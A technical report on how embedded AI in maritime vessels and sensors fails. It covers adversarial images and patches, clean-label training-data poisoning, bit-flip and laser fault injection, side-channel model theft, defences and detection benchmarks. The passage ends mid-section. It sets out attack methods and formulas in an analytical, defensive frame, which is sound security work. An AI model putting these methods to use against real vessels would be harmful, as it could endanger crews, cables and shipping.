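# How AI fails in critical maritime systems: misclassification, missed deadlines, IP theft and data disclosure

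## The four failures, their consequences and the systems at sea

Embedded AI is a trained model that runs on a chip inside a vessel or sensor rather than on a distant server. At sea, such models steer uncrewed surface and underwater vessels, look for mines, monitor shipping and check onboard networks for signs of an attack. They can fail in four ways: the model gives a wrong answer, it gives a right answer too late, someone copies the model, or someone obtains the data it was trained on or is processing.

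Suppose an uncrewed underwater vessel is inspecting a power cable on the seabed. A model marks the cable in each camera image, and the vessel steers along the mark. If the model marks an old rope lying across the cable, the vessel follows the rope. The model might also classify a torn stretch of the cable's armour as intact. Both errors are misclassification, which also covers missing an object or detecting one that isn't there. The model misses a deadline if it correctly recognises an anchor chain ahead, but a second after the vessel had to turn. A competitor commits IP theft by buying a vessel of the same type and copying the model, which is its owner's intellectual property, from the vessel's memory. The theft need not change how the vessel behaves. Data disclosure happens when an outsider recovers the camera images, which show where the cable runs and where its protection is thin.

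### Where the scheme comes from

The four failures come from Méndez Real (2025), *Security of Embedded AI*, a lecture at ARCHI 2025, a French school on computer architecture. Maria Méndez Real has worked on hardware security since 2014 and has held a junior professor's chair on swarms of autonomous maritime drones at the Université Bretagne Sud since September 2024. An early slide gives examples of how drones use AI: autonomous navigation, cable detection and following, mine detection, surveillance and traffic monitoring, and intrusion detection. A few slides later, Méndez Real lists the four failures as what can go wrong, along with five consequences: unreliable AI, mission failure, collateral damage, data disclosure and money loss.

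That is more or less the whole scheme. It is a lecture slide, not a worked-out standard, and it has no definitions or likelihoods. It introduced a talk on a narrower topic, recovering a model's inputs from the physical traces of a chip.

The slide cites two French works. *Sensibilisation et initiation à la cybersécurité* (2015) is an introductory course that ANSSI, the French national cybersecurity agency, distributes to teachers. The other work is a 2021 technical report by Pierre-Alain Moëllic and colleagues on the security of neural networks in embedded software. It is probably the first public deliverable of PICTURE, a project on the same subject that Moëllic, of the research institute CEA-Leti, coordinated from 2021 to 2024. That deliverable, on the state of the art and threat modelling, was planned for July 2021. The maritime application seems to have been added in the lecture. PICTURE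 concentrated on face recognition and small microcontrollers, according to the French research agency ANR's project page, *Physical and Intrinsic Security of Embedded Neural Networks*, and the ANSSI course takes its examples from company websites and data breaches.

The importance of each failure differs among the five uses. In navigation and cable following, the model's output moves the vessel within seconds, so a wrong or late output can cause a collision before anyone notices. Mine detection often leaves time to review the sonar images, but a missed mine may lead to the loss of a ship, while a false alarm only requires a second look. Surveillance models use data from cameras, radar or the Automatic Identification System (AIS), the radio broadcasts in which ships report their identity, position and course. These models mostly inform people, so their errors do harm through what those people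 then do or fail to do. An intrusion detection system monitors network or equipment data for signs of an attack, rather than the sea, and every attacker on the network has a reason to want it to be wrong.

### From sensor to decision

On the cable vessel, a camera turns the scene into a grid of numbers. Software crops and scales the grid, and the chip runs the model on it. The model returns a label with a score, such as "cable, 0.93", and a position in the image. Control software compares the score with a threshold and turns the position into a command to the thrusters. In a surveillance sensor, the last step is an alarm or a mark on an operator's screen.

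The model is usually a neural network, in which layers of simple units pass numbers forward. Méndez Real and Salvador (2021), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks*, give the calculation that each unit performs:

$$y = \text{Activation}\left(\sum_i w_i x_i + b\right)$$

Here the $x_i$ are the outputs of the previous layer, the $w_i$ are weights, $b$ is an offset called the bias, and the activation is a non-linear function. Training sets the weights and biases from examples with known answers. Inference, the stage that runs at sea, applies them to new inputs. A thief wants the architecture (the number of layers, the units in each, the activation function) and the weights, which together reproduce the model. The weights are the expensive part to produce.

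These multiplications take time and energy, so designers shrink models to fit small chips. The most drastic method Méndez Real and Salvador describe is binarization, which reduces a network's weights and activations to single bits. A binarized network needs far less storage and computation but loses some accuracy.

ANR lists privacy, power and latency as the general reasons for running models on the device. At sea, weak communication links also favour processing images on board instead of sending them ashore. Radio hardly penetrates seawater, so a submerged vessel usually communicates by sound, which travels at about 1,500 metres a second. A query to a support ship three kilometres away and the ship's reply take four seconds in total to travel through the water, plus any computing time, and the acoustic channel is much too narrow for live video at that range. A surface vessel with a satellite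 link does better until the link drops. Transmission also drains the battery, though so does the chip, which is another reason why models aboard are small.

A model that runs on board is exposed to theft and tampering. CEA-Leti's *Laying the groundwork for robust AI certifications* points out that the parameters of such models are stored in the device's own memory, where attackers can try to copy or alter them. If the model ran on a server, its owner could at least restrict physical access to the machine.

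Running the model aboard shortens delays but does not remove deadlines. A deadline is the time by which the system has to act on an output. Suppose the cable vessel moves at 1.5 metres a second, sees nine metres ahead and needs six metres to stop. That leaves three metres, so the command to stop must come within two seconds of an obstacle coming into view. If the model normally answers in half a second, the vessel has 1.5 seconds of slack, the time between the normal arrival of an output and its deadline. If silt cuts the view to seven metres, the deadline shrinks to about 0.67 seconds and the slack to less than 0.2, even though the model, chip and speed are unchanged. Whether a response time measured on a bench is short enough therefore depends on the deadline it has to meet.

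### Integrity, availability and confidentiality

Security engineers classify failures by the property they break. ANSSI defines integrity as the accuracy and completeness of an asset, availability as authorized users' ability to access it when they need it, and confidentiality as limiting access to those users. For embedded AI, these properties mean that outputs are correct, outputs arrive when needed, and secrets are not disclosed.

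Misclassification is a failure of integrity, but only in a loose sense. In the ANSSI course, protecting integrity means guarding an asset against illegitimate changes, which should be detectable and correctable. A model that mistakes a rope for a cable may still be identical to the file its maker installed, so checking the file would reveal no change. Researchers on embedded AI use the term more broadly, to cover a model's outputs. In *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models*, Dumont, Moëllic and colleagues (2021) count altered inputs as attacks on a model's integrity, even though the attacker has not changed the model itself.

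A missed deadline breaks availability. ANSSI's wording fits this case exactly because it requires access at the wanted moment, and an answer that arrives after the collision is too late. The slide also includes the phrase "denial of service", the usual name for an attack on availability. Availability seems to be the easiest of the three properties to forget. ANR's page on PICTURE names all three in its statement of aims, but mentions only integrity and confidentiality when describing the future threat models.

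IP theft and data disclosure both break confidentiality, but they are worth separating because the secrets usually have different owners. The model belongs to the company that trained it, while the images of the seabed belong to the cable's operator or, in a naval survey, to a state. A manufacturer has strong reason to protect the model, but perhaps less reason to spend money protecting the images.

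How much each property matters depends on the asset. The ANSSI course rates a simple company website as needing very strong availability and integrity but little confidentiality, since everything on it is public. A model that recognises buoys for a ferry would have similar needs, leaving aside its maker's interest in keeping it secret. A covert survey of the seabed has nearly the opposite needs, since its operator can wait a day for the answers but must avoid a leak.

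The course has a fourth criterion that the lecture's scheme leaves out: proof, the ability to reconstruct with enough confidence what happened to an asset and who was responsible. The omission matters on a vessel without witnesses. If nobody can recover the camera's images, the model's output and the time of that output, an investigator will struggle to tell a misclassification from a late answer, or either from an attack.

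### Accident and attack

The ANSSI course separates *sûreté*, protection against malfunctions and accidents, from *sécurité*, protection against deliberate malicious acts. The lecture is about the second, but two of the four failures can happen without an attacker. Silt or a type of cable absent from the training images can cause a wrong label. A processor that slows down to cool itself or a crowded scene with more objects to process can cause a late answer.

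IP theft involves an attacker but can happen without any malfunction. Méndez Real and Salvador call an attacker passive if they only observe what the device gives off while it computes. Such an attacker can work while the vessel completes its survey with every output correct and on time, so good performance at sea is no evidence that the model is still secret. Data disclosure usually involves someone hostile too, but a vessel that drifts ashore with unencrypted images in its memory exposes them without any attack.

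The distinction between accidents and attacks affects what a test can establish. According to the ANSSI course, accidents can be treated statistically and attacks cannot, although one can still judge the level of risk and the impact beforehand. If a detector errs on one test image in a thousand, its operator can roughly estimate how often it will err at sea, provided that conditions there resemble those in the test images. That error rate is poor evidence of how the detector will perform under attack, because an attacker can search for an image that causes an error and then present it every time. The remedies also differ. Running a second copy of the model on a second chip guards against a hardware fault, but both copies will make the same mistake on the same altered image.

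### From failure to consequence

The scheme has two practical weaknesses. It lists data disclosure as both a failure and a consequence, so a careless count includes the same leak twice. The text of the slide also does not show which failure leads to which consequence.

Data disclosure is listed as both a failure and a consequence, but the two meanings are easy to separate. As a failure, it is the exposure of the model's training data or the data it is processing. As a consequence, it is any loss of secret data that follows from one of the other failures, for instance when an intrusion detection model fails to detect an intruder who then copies the ship's files. Matching failures to consequences takes more guesswork. The routes in the table are inferences from the definitions and the cable example, and Méndez Real did not propose them.

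| Consequence | Misclassification | Missed deadline | IP theft | Data disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable AI | Operators cannot trust the labels | Right answers are useless at working speed | Only if the copy helps a later attack | Little direct effect |
| Mission failure | Vessel follows a rope; damage goes unreported | Vessel loses the cable or stops early | Only if the copy helps a later attack | A covert survey loses its point |
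| Collateral damage | Vessel hits a diver, a boat or the cable | Vessel turns too late | Only if the copy helps a later attack | Others use the leaked route to damage the cable |
| Data disclosure | A missed intruder copies files | The alarm comes after the files have left | The copy may reveal training data | This is the failure itself |
| Money loss | Repairs, claims, a second survey | Repairs, claims, lost ship time | A rival uses or sells the model | Claims and lost contracts |

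Misclassification and missed deadlines affect every row of the table, which is one reason to treat them first. IP theft is mild by comparison as long as the thief only uses the copied model. But Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues (2023), in *When Side-Channel Attacks Break the Black-Box Property of Embedded Artificial Intelligence*, describe how information that leaks from a chip can help an attacker construct inputs that fool the model. A breach of confidentiality can therefore lead to a misclassification months later on a different vessel.

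Whether a failure has consequences depends a good deal on the fallback, which is what the vessel does when its AI gives a wrong answer, a late one or none. The cable vessel might stop and hover. A surface vessel might hand over to an operator in a remote operations centre, the station on shore or on another ship from which people supervise or steer it. Stopping when no answer comes leaves the survey unfinished but avoids a possible collision. That is normally the better outcome, though less obviously so in the middle of a shipping lane. These fallbacks also depend on detecting the failure. A missing answer is easy to detect, but a wrong label given with high confidence is hard to detect, and theft does not trigger a fallback.

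### Attacks and what the attacker can reach

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered to make a model get it wrong. Dumont and colleagues stress that the change is very small or fits the context, like graffiti on a road sign, so that a person would hardly remark on it. A latency attack uses an input or tampering to make the model do more work, so that it answers later or uses more energy. In a lecture, Méndez Real calls these two attacks "accuracy abuse" and "performance abuse".

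A side channel is a physical trace of computation, such as power use, electromagnetic emission or timing, that reveals what a chip is computing. It exists because transistors draw current when they switch, and the data determines which ones switch. An attacker records the trace, guesses values for a secret such as one weight, predicts the trace each guess would produce, and keeps the guess whose prediction best matches the recording. Engineers developed the method to recover encryption keys, and Méndez Real and Salvador date its first use on neural networks to 2018.

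In fault injection, the active counterpart, the attacker disturbs the chip so that it computes or stores a wrong value. CEA-Leti reports that flipping a few bits in the stored parameters could significantly degrade an image model. An attacker can therefore compromise integrity through the input, the parameters in memory or, according to ANR's page, the instructions of the program that runs the model.

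Which of these attacks is possible depends on attacker access, meaning what the attacker can reach. There are four kinds.

- The scene that the sensor sees. Anyone who can put an object in front of the camera or sonar has this, with no need to break into anything. It suffices for adversarial examples and for some latency attacks.
- The network, including the vessel's radio links and the cables between its computers. From here an attacker may alter data on its way to the model, or reach the computer that hosts it. The University of Plymouth's *SAIMAS* project (2024–2025) deliberately studied these hosting systems on autonomous ships and left the AI itself aside.
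- The same chip, where the attacker's own program or circuit runs beside the model. The two share memory or a power supply, and the attacker can measure the model's activity from inside, without ever coming near the vessel.
- The device itself, in the hand or close enough for a probe. This is the access that most side-channel and fault experiments assume. For a camera on a quay it may take a ladder, whereas for a vessel under way somebody has to catch it first.

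Apart from their access, attackers differ in how much they know about the model. Méndez Real and Salvador describe a black-box attacker as one who does not know the model but can submit inputs and observe the outputs. A grey-box attacker knows part of the model, and a white-box attacker knows all of it and the training data too. At sea, an attacker may observe even less than the black-box case assumes, because somebody who floats an object in front of a vessel sees only whether the vessel turns, not the label the model assigns.

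Some attacks also begin with what the survey calls a profiling phase. Attackers study an identical device that they fully control and learn what its traces look like for known inputs before approaching the real target. Obtaining an identical device is a serious obstacle if the target is a one-off naval prototype, but if it is a survey vessel on open sale, attackers mostly just need the money to buy one.

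## Laboratory experiments on misclassification

A detector aboard a vessel can misclassify objects because the sea looks different from its training images, someone has altered its input, someone has altered its training data, or bits have flipped in its chip's memory. Researchers have reproduced all four causes in the laboratory, mostly with camera images.

### From an image to a label and a score

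Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, write a ship detector as a function:

$$f(x;\theta)=\{B_i, C_i, S_i\}_{i=1}^{N}$$

Here $x$ is the image and $\theta$ the model's weights. The detector returns $N$ entries, each with a box $B_i$ around a suspected object, a class $C_i$ such as "ship", and a confidence score $S_i$, usually between 0 and 1. The network passes small filters over the image. Early layers respond to edges and textures, and later layers combine these into larger shapes. Most networks reduce the resolution along the way, so one cell in a late layer may summarise 32 by 32 pixels. The last layers turn the numbers in each cell into boxes and scores, and the software drops entries that score below a threshold. A segmentation model labels each pixel, for instance as water, sky or obstacle, instead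 of drawing boxes.

People easily read too much into a confidence score. Training raises the score for correct answers on the training images, but this does not guarantee that answers scored 0.93 will be right 93% of the time on a foggy morning unlike anything in those images.

Sonar data must first be turned into an image before the network can classify it. A side-scan sonar sends a pulse of sound to either side and records the strength of the echo over time, which gives one line of the image. As the vehicle moves, successive lines form an image in which a solid object appears as a bright patch with a shadow behind it. The network then classifies this image much as it would a photograph.

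Benchmarks commonly score detectors on recall, the share of real objects that the detector finds, and precision, the share of its reports that match a real object. A lower confidence threshold finds more objects but usually adds false alarms, so many benchmarks combine the two measures into one number, $F1 = 2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall. Benchmarks also use intersection over union (IoU) to measure how well a predicted region fits the true one. IoU is the area the two regions share divided by the area they cover together.

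### Misses without an attacker

Small objects cause much of the misclassification. *4th Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi)* (Kiefer, Augustin and colleagues, 2026) reports on five contests for vision models, one of which used thermal images from German, British and Dutch waters. In that set, 63.4% of the labelled objects were smaller than 32 by 32 pixels, and the median navigational object, such as a buoy, measured about 8 by 19 pixels. In a late layer whose cells each cover 32 by 32 pixels, an object of that size fills about 15% of one cell, and the surrounding water fills the rest. Early layers keep the detail, but they also react to water texture, reflected highlights, rain, fog and clutter along the shore, according to *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (2026). *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario*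 (2026) also lists glare, wakes and rapid changes in appearance as problems in drone images.

The LaRS benchmark, a collection of scenes viewed from uncrewed surface vessels, gives a rough idea of how much detection performance models lose on small hardware. In the 2026 embedded contest, each model had to run with 8-bit numbers on a small Luxonis device, accept images of 768 by 384 pixels and process at least 30 a second. *3rd Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi) 2025* (Kiefer, Žust and colleagues, 2025) reports a contest on LaRS without these limits. The table compares how well the winners found dynamic obstacles, a group that includes boats, buoys and swimmers.

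| Model | Contest | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaterFormer | 2025, unrestricted | 88.0% | 81.6% | 84.7% |
| RSOS-Net | 2025, embedded | 67.9% | 66.4% | 67.1% |
| DSOS-Net | 2026, embedded | 69.7% | 62.6% | 66.0% |

The best embedded model of 2026 misses three obstacles in ten, and more than a third of its detections are false. Its F1 is slightly below that of the previous year's winner. The gap to WaterFormer is large, but it doesn't measure the hardware limit alone because the models also differ in design and training. DSOS-Net's IoU, averaged over water, sky and obstacles, is nevertheless 93.8%. Water and sky fill most of the pixels, so a model can label nearly the whole image correctly and still miss a swimmer. Buyers should therefore ask for the recall on small obstacles.

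Models performed much worse at night in another 2026 contest, which gave them colour, thermal and lidar (laser ranging) data together. The winner's IoU for dynamic obstacles was 78.8% on the daytime images and 35.4% on the night images. The runner-up's fell from 70.3% to 7.4%, and the third-placed model's from 60.7% to 13.5%. Darkness hardly affects thermal and lidar sensors, so they probably still provided useful data that the models did not use enough. Part of the drop may also have occurred because the teams had labels for the daytime images but not for the night ones, so they could tune their models to daytime conditions.

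Published scores for sonar look better. *Underwater SONAR Image Classification and Analysis using LIME-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists earlier classifiers with accuracies from 88% to 94.81%. These figures come from undisturbed images in general collections of underwater objects, so they are weak evidence about mines on a cluttered seabed. A classifier that only names the object in an image also has an easier task than a detector, which must find the object first. Disturbances can occur naturally in sonar images as well. *Sonar-based Deep Learning in Underwater Robotics* (2024) treats black lines in side-scan images, where information is missing, as a natural counterpart to an attack.

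### Inputs altered on purpose

To construct an adversarial example, an attacker looks for a small change $\delta$ that makes the model's error as large as possible:

$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(f(x+\delta;\theta),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon$$

The loss $L$ measures how far the output is from the correct answer $y$. Training adjusts the weights to lower it, whereas the attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to raise it. The condition on the right means that no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$. The simplest method, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step:

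$$x' = x+\epsilon\cdot\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss. Each pixel has only a slight effect, but an image of 768 by 384 pixels has almost 295,000 of them, and the method changes them all at once in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent repeats this in many smaller steps and trims the total change back to $\epsilon$ whenever it exceeds that limit.

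The best-known maritime test of these methods, now mostly of historical interest, is *Evaluating the Vulnerability of YOLOv5 to Adversarial Attacks* (Lee and Lee, 2023). Lee and Lee retrained YOLOv5s, a small general-purpose detector, on SMD-Plus, a corrected set of video frames from the Singapore Maritime Dataset. The retrained detector reached an accuracy of 0.896 on the test images. Lee and Lee then altered those images with four attack methods, using six other networks to calculate the changes. This imitates an attacker who lacks the target's weights and hopes that an image made to fool one network will fool another. With a brightness change of $\epsilon=0.01$, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), accuracy fell to between 0.809 and 0.873. With $\epsilon=0.1$, or about 25 of 255 brightness steps, it fell to between 0.355 and 0.768. The lowest accuracy was 0.009, at $\epsilon=0.3$.

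The abstract describes tampering with training data, but the tables show results from a normally trained model tested on altered images. They also include no comparison with random noise of the same strength. A change of 0.3 badly degrades any picture, so the near-total failures at that level are weak evidence about the effect of clever attacks. The results for small changes are more informative, and at $\epsilon=0.05$ accuracy mostly stayed above 0.7. The accuracy on unaltered images may also be too high. Neighbouring video frames look almost alike, so if the frames were split randomly, the training and test sets would contain near-copies of the same images.

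A digital attack of this kind needs access to the image after the camera has produced it. An attacker with access only to the scene must print a pattern and fix it to a buoy or hull, which is much harder. The attacker controls only the patch, not the rest of the picture. Printing changes the colours, and spray, haze and motion blur change them again. Distance is perhaps the worst problem. With a 60-degree lens and an image 768 pixels wide, a one-metre patch spans about 33 pixels at 20 metres. At 200 metres it spans about three, and almost nothing of the pattern remains. But the patch needn't be faint, because people ignore plenty of odd markings on boats.

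The usual way round these difficulties is to optimise the patch for many views at once. Zhang and colleagues state the aim as

$$\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D,\;t\sim T}\Big[L\big(f(A(\delta,x,t)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

where $A$ applies the patch $\delta$ to an image $x$ from the data set $D$ under a random transformation $t$, such as a crop, a rotation or a change in brightness. The patch has to raise the loss on average over all these cases, so it can't depend on the exact pixels of one picture. But the simulated changes only help if they resemble the real ones, and when researchers at the University of Plymouth attacked real maritime systems, the effects differed from those in the laboratory.

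Zhang and colleagues attacked a YOLOv5-M ship detector for images from synthetic aperture radar, which combines echoes recorded along the radar's path into a detailed picture. They used 100 random test images from a public set with 39,729 labelled ships. The attack lowered mAP50, a score that counts a box as correct if its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5, from 97.9% to 37.2%. The share of ships missed rose from 4.0% to 41.3%, and false alarms rose from 0.043 to 1.021 per image. They report that the altered images also caused errors in larger versions of the same detector and in several models from the newer YOLOv11 family.

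The experiment was purely digital, although the title refers to a physically realizable patch. The method subtracts a pattern from the pixels that show the ship. To do this at sea, a transmitter would have to send the radar a signal that produces the pattern once the radar has processed all its echoes. The comparison with rival patches, the best of which left mAP50 at 64.0%, also favors the new method, because the experiment used the true labels to place the new patches but placed the rival ones at random. The experiment also did not test dimming the ships by the same amount without the pattern, so it is unclear how much of the effect comes from the pattern.

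Models that process optical satellite images have the same weakness. Bouhlal and Brust, in *Multi-Layer Adversarial Detection for Ship Segmentation on NVIDIA Jetson Orin*, ran a segmentation model called DeepLabV3+ on an embedded computer. It reached an IoU of 0.90 on clean validation images from the Airbus Ship Detection set. The paper shows the drop under attack only in a chart, but in one example a one-step change with $\epsilon=0.02$ removes most or all of a ship from the output. *Sonar-based Deep Learning in Underwater Robotics* describes LASA, an attack on side-scan sonar images that relies on the Lambertian model, a simple rule for how a rough surface scatters energy at different angles. Basing the changes on the physics of the echo at least addresses whether anyone could produce them underwater.

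### Poisoned training data

An attacker can poison training data without coming near the vessel, for instance by tampering with a public set of ship images that a developer later downloads. In a clean-label attack, every poisoned image has a label that looks correct, so a person checking the set sees a boat labelled "boat". The attacker takes a picture of one class and alters it slightly until the network's inner layers represent it much like a chosen picture from another class. The network learns to attach the first class's label to features of the other class, and later misclassifies objects with those features.

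Lee and Lee's second study, *Vulnerability of Clean-Label Poisoning Attack for Object Detection* (2023), applies clean-label poisoning to a piracy scenario. Pirates film an approach, use the footage to poison a set of images, and publish the set as training data. A developer of a collision avoidance system trains a detector on it and gets high accuracy in training, but the finished detector classifies the pirates' boat as a ferry. In the test, the detector misclassified all 168 frames of one video clip. In another clip of 528 frames, it misclassified none and missed the object in two. A targeted error can therefore affect every frame of one scene and none of another, so an ordinary test set may never reveal it. However, frames from the same clip are not independent, so these 696 frames are closer to two observations than to 696.

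*Adversarial Attack on Autonomous Ships Navigation* also applies clean-label poisoning to YOLOv5 with Singapore images and finds the largest loss of accuracy for small and mid-sized vessels. Detectors already perform poorly on small craft, so a developer who sees low scores for them will probably blame the boats' size and miss the tampering.

### Flipped bits

The harm from flipping a bit in a stored weight depends on which bit flips. In the usual 8-bit format, the number 3 is stored as 00000011. Flipping the last bit changes it to 2, which hardly matters, but flipping the first changes it to −125. In 32-bit floating point, one flip can turn 0.5 into about $1.7\times10^{38}$. Small embedded models that use 8-bit weights are partly protected because no single flip can produce such a large value.

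Neural networks often tolerate a stray fault because their computation is spread across many units. Tajik and Ganji (2020) warn against relying on this in *Artificial Neural Networks and Fault Injection Attacks*. Tolerance depends on a network's size, architecture and training, and it may be missing in networks small enough to fit on a vessel's chip. They also note that the last two layers are of particular interest to attackers. A fault there has few later layers to absorb it.

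Ahmadi, Aghapour and colleagues (2026), in *MAED*, compare four published attacks.

| Attack | What it changes | Faults needed | Knowledge of the model | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitFlip | Weights | 11–20 | Full | Cloud |
| DeepHammer | Weights | 11–23 | Full | Cloud |
| DeepLaser | Activation functions | 5–15 | Partial | Embedded chip |
| FrameFlip | Shared library code | 1 | None | Cloud |

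A model with ten million 8-bit weights has 80 million bits, so 20 flips affect one bit in four million. The attacks succeed because the attacker chooses the bits carefully. BitFlip tries candidates one after another and keeps those that damage accuracy most, while DeepHammer looks for chains of flips whose effects grow from layer to layer. Both need the exact weights, so the attacker must start again when the model is updated. FrameFlip does not need the weights because it changes one bit in the mathematical code that many AI programs share. All three attacks use Rowhammer, which disturbs memory cells by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows. Rowhammer requires the attacker's software to run on the same machine but needs no physical contact.

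The attack in DeepLaser is closer to one on a captured vessel or a camera on a quay. A laser pulse makes the chip skip an instruction while it computes an activation function. ReLU, for example, outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, but the skip can force its output to zero whatever the input, so that one unit stops contributing. Ahmadi and colleagues explain that activation functions are good targets because an error in this non-linear step can distort the signal drastically, whereas an error in a weighted sum passes on in proportion and later layers can partly absorb it. The attacker needs physical access to the device, precise timing and knowledge of the compiled program.

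Many other results come from simulation, where a program changes the stored numbers without a fault in the chip. Yu, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems*, reviewed 160 papers and code repositories and found discrepancies between the faults that simulation tools produce and the failures of real systems. Simulation can show which bits are dangerous to flip, but not how often salt, heat or an intruder would flip them.

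### Errors that last from frame to frame

A camera on a moving vessel captures many frames during an approach, but a detector can miss an object in all of them if the misses share a cause. Suppose a detector misses a buoy in 10% of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance that it misses the buoy in five frames in a row is $0.1^5 = 0.00001$, or once in 100,000 approaches. Now suppose that the misses have a single lasting cause, such as low sun behind the buoy or a patch on its side, which spoils every frame in one approach out of ten. The detector still misses the buoy in 10% of all frames, but it misses the buoy throughout about 10% of approaches, which is 10,000 times as often as with independent misses.

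Real misses are a mixture. If a lasting cause spoils a share $c$ of approaches, and in the others each frame independently misses at a rate $q$, the chance of missing the object in all $n$ frames is

$$P = c+(1-c)\,q^{\,n}$$

If $c$ is 5% and $q$ is about 5.3%, the camera again misses the buoy in 10% of frames overall, and it misses the buoy in all five frames in 5% of approaches. Adding frames shrinks the second term but not the first, so a faster camera barely helps. A second sensor such as radar can help if the same cause doesn't disable it too.

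A benchmark that scores single images measures only the overall 10% and leaves $c$ unknown, although $c$ is the number that matters for a vessel that crosses the buoy's path once. The poisoning experiment is an extreme case, with every frame misclassified in one clip and none in the other. To estimate $c$ for natural causes, testers would have to count whole encounters, which takes far more sea time than collecting frames.

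Experiments like these can show that a weakness exists and measure its size on a particular data set. They are useful for comparing two detectors or checking whether a defence works, but they can't establish how often the weakness will matter at sea. A benchmark's mix of fog, glare and calm water may differ from the mix off a given coast, and a 41.3% miss rate under attack doesn't indicate how many people would attempt one.

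### Defences and their cost

In the thermal contest, a team from HD Korea Shipbuilding corrected inconsistent labels for wind turbines and gained 0.027 in average precision, a score from 0 to 1. Kiefer and colleagues call this the contest's largest gain from any single technique. Correcting labels adds no computation when the model runs at sea. A second network that finds the horizon and rejects supposed buoys above it added another 0.012.

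Combining several detectors is much slower. On a desktop graphics card, one of the team's models processed about 15 images a second, but the full combination of nine sources processed 1.5. The contest winner took two to three minutes per image on a data-centre processor. It reached an average precision of 0.487, compared with 0.314 for a standard detector that ran at about 32 images a second. The winner had also trained on the unlabelled test images, so its score may overstate its performance on new ones. Such a system is too slow for steering a vessel that must react within seconds, but a surveyor reviewing images ashore might be able to use it.

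Nautical charts can help a system identify buoys. In a contest on matching buoys to a chart, the winner used the chart to predict where each buoy should appear in the image. The winner achieved a precision of 0.92 and a recall of 0.69, compared with 0.31 and 0.29 for the organisers' baseline, although the winner also used a stronger detector. The method cannot help detect drifting containers or small boats, because they are not on the chart.

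One option for defending against adversarial examples is to include them in training. *ROSAR* (2024) applies this approach, called adversarial re-training, to object detectors for side-scan sonar, and *Sonar-based Deep Learning in Underwater Robotics* suggests using images with natural data loss in the same way. Training takes more computation, but a retrained model of the same size needs no more on the vessel.

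Another option is to check each image before trusting the result. Bouhlal and Brust trained a separate classifier on simple properties of the image, such as its texture and fine detail. It distinguished altered satellite images from clean ones with 99.2% to 100% accuracy, depending on the alteration. Readings of the computer's power, temperature and load did no better than chance. However, Bouhlal and Brust trained a classifier for each alteration and tested it on the same kind, so an attacker with a new method might get past it. For the one-step attack, the classifier also wrongly flagged 14 of 3,000 clean images, which at 30 images a second would mean a false alarm roughly every seven seconds. Several of the "attacks" were just blur or noise, which bad weather can also produce. Bouhlal and Brust do not report how long the check takes to run.

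The traditional defence against faults in the chip is to run three copies of a component and take a majority vote, which roughly triples the hardware. Another method needs less hardware. It records the range of values that each layer normally produces and raises an alarm when a value falls well outside that range. This catches the enormous values that a flipped bit in a floating-point number can produce, but may miss a wrong value of ordinary size.

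MAED, the defence from Ahmadi and colleagues, detects faults in activation functions by checking whether their outputs satisfy a mathematical identity. For the sigmoid function, $y = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, a correct result must satisfy $1/y - 1 = e^{-x}$. MAED computes $e^{-x}$ separately with a short series and reports an error if the two sides differ by more than a set tolerance. In simulations, it detected close to 100% of faults. It added less than 1% to the clock cycles on a small microcontroller. On a reconfigurable chip, it needed almost no extra circuitry but made the sigmoid and the similar tanh function about 20% slower. MAED doesn't protect the weights, so BitFlip and DeepHammer would still work, and Ahmadi and colleagues recommend combining it with a separate defence for the memory that holds the weights.

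## Data studies of AI that monitors ship traffic and onboard networks

AI used for surveillance and intrusion detection misclassifies when it raises an alarm about harmless activity or misses hostile activity, such as an intrusion into the ship's network or a fishing vessel switching off its AIS beside a closed zone.

### Normal behaviour and the alarm threshold

Some detectors learn from labelled examples of attacks, but such examples are scarce at sea, and a new attack may resemble none of them. An anomaly detector instead learns what is normal and flags whatever differs from it. *VessiGuard* (Kanumuri, Rachakonda and colleagues) describes a 2026 prototype that does this for a ship's track and engine. Two models score each record, which is a window of readings at one-minute intervals, including position, speed, turn rate, engine temperature and fuel use.

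The first is an autoencoder, a network that squeezes the window into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the original. It has trained on ordinary sailing, so it rebuilds ordinary sailing well and strange movements badly. In its simplest form, the error is

$$e=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\hat{x}_i)^2$$

where the $x_i$ are the $n$ readings in the window and the $\hat{x}_i$ are the rebuilt values. The autoencoder is of a type called LSTM (long short-term memory), which processes the readings in order and carries information forward, so a turn can count as odd because of what came before it.

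The second model, an Isolation Forest, splits the data at random values and counts how many splits it takes to separate one reading from all the others. An engine temperature of zero is alone after a few splits, while a normal reading sits in a crowd and takes many. The forest does this with 300 random trees and averages the counts. The prototype then combines the two scores, each scaled from 0 to 1, and raises an alarm when the result reaches a threshold $\tau$:

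$$s=\alpha\,s_{\text{LSTM}}+(1-\alpha)\,s_{\text{IF}},\qquad \text{alarm if } s\ge\tau$$

Kanumuri and colleagues set $\alpha$ between 0.3 and 0.7 and argue that the combined score resists manipulation of a single variable. But averaging can also hide an attack. With $\alpha=0.5$, a track score of 0.9 and an engine score of 0.1 give 0.5, which would not trigger an alert at a threshold of 0.6.

One simple way to set the threshold $\tau$ is to run the detector on ordinary records and pick the score that one in a thousand exceeds. The false-alarm rate is then 0.1%, provided that later records resemble these. The detection rate still depends on how far the hostile records lie from the normal ones. Kanumuri and colleagues either aim for a target false-alarm rate or choose the threshold with the best F1. The second option needs examples of attacks, and the threshold it gives changes with the share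 of attacks in the test data.

### Why most alarms can be false

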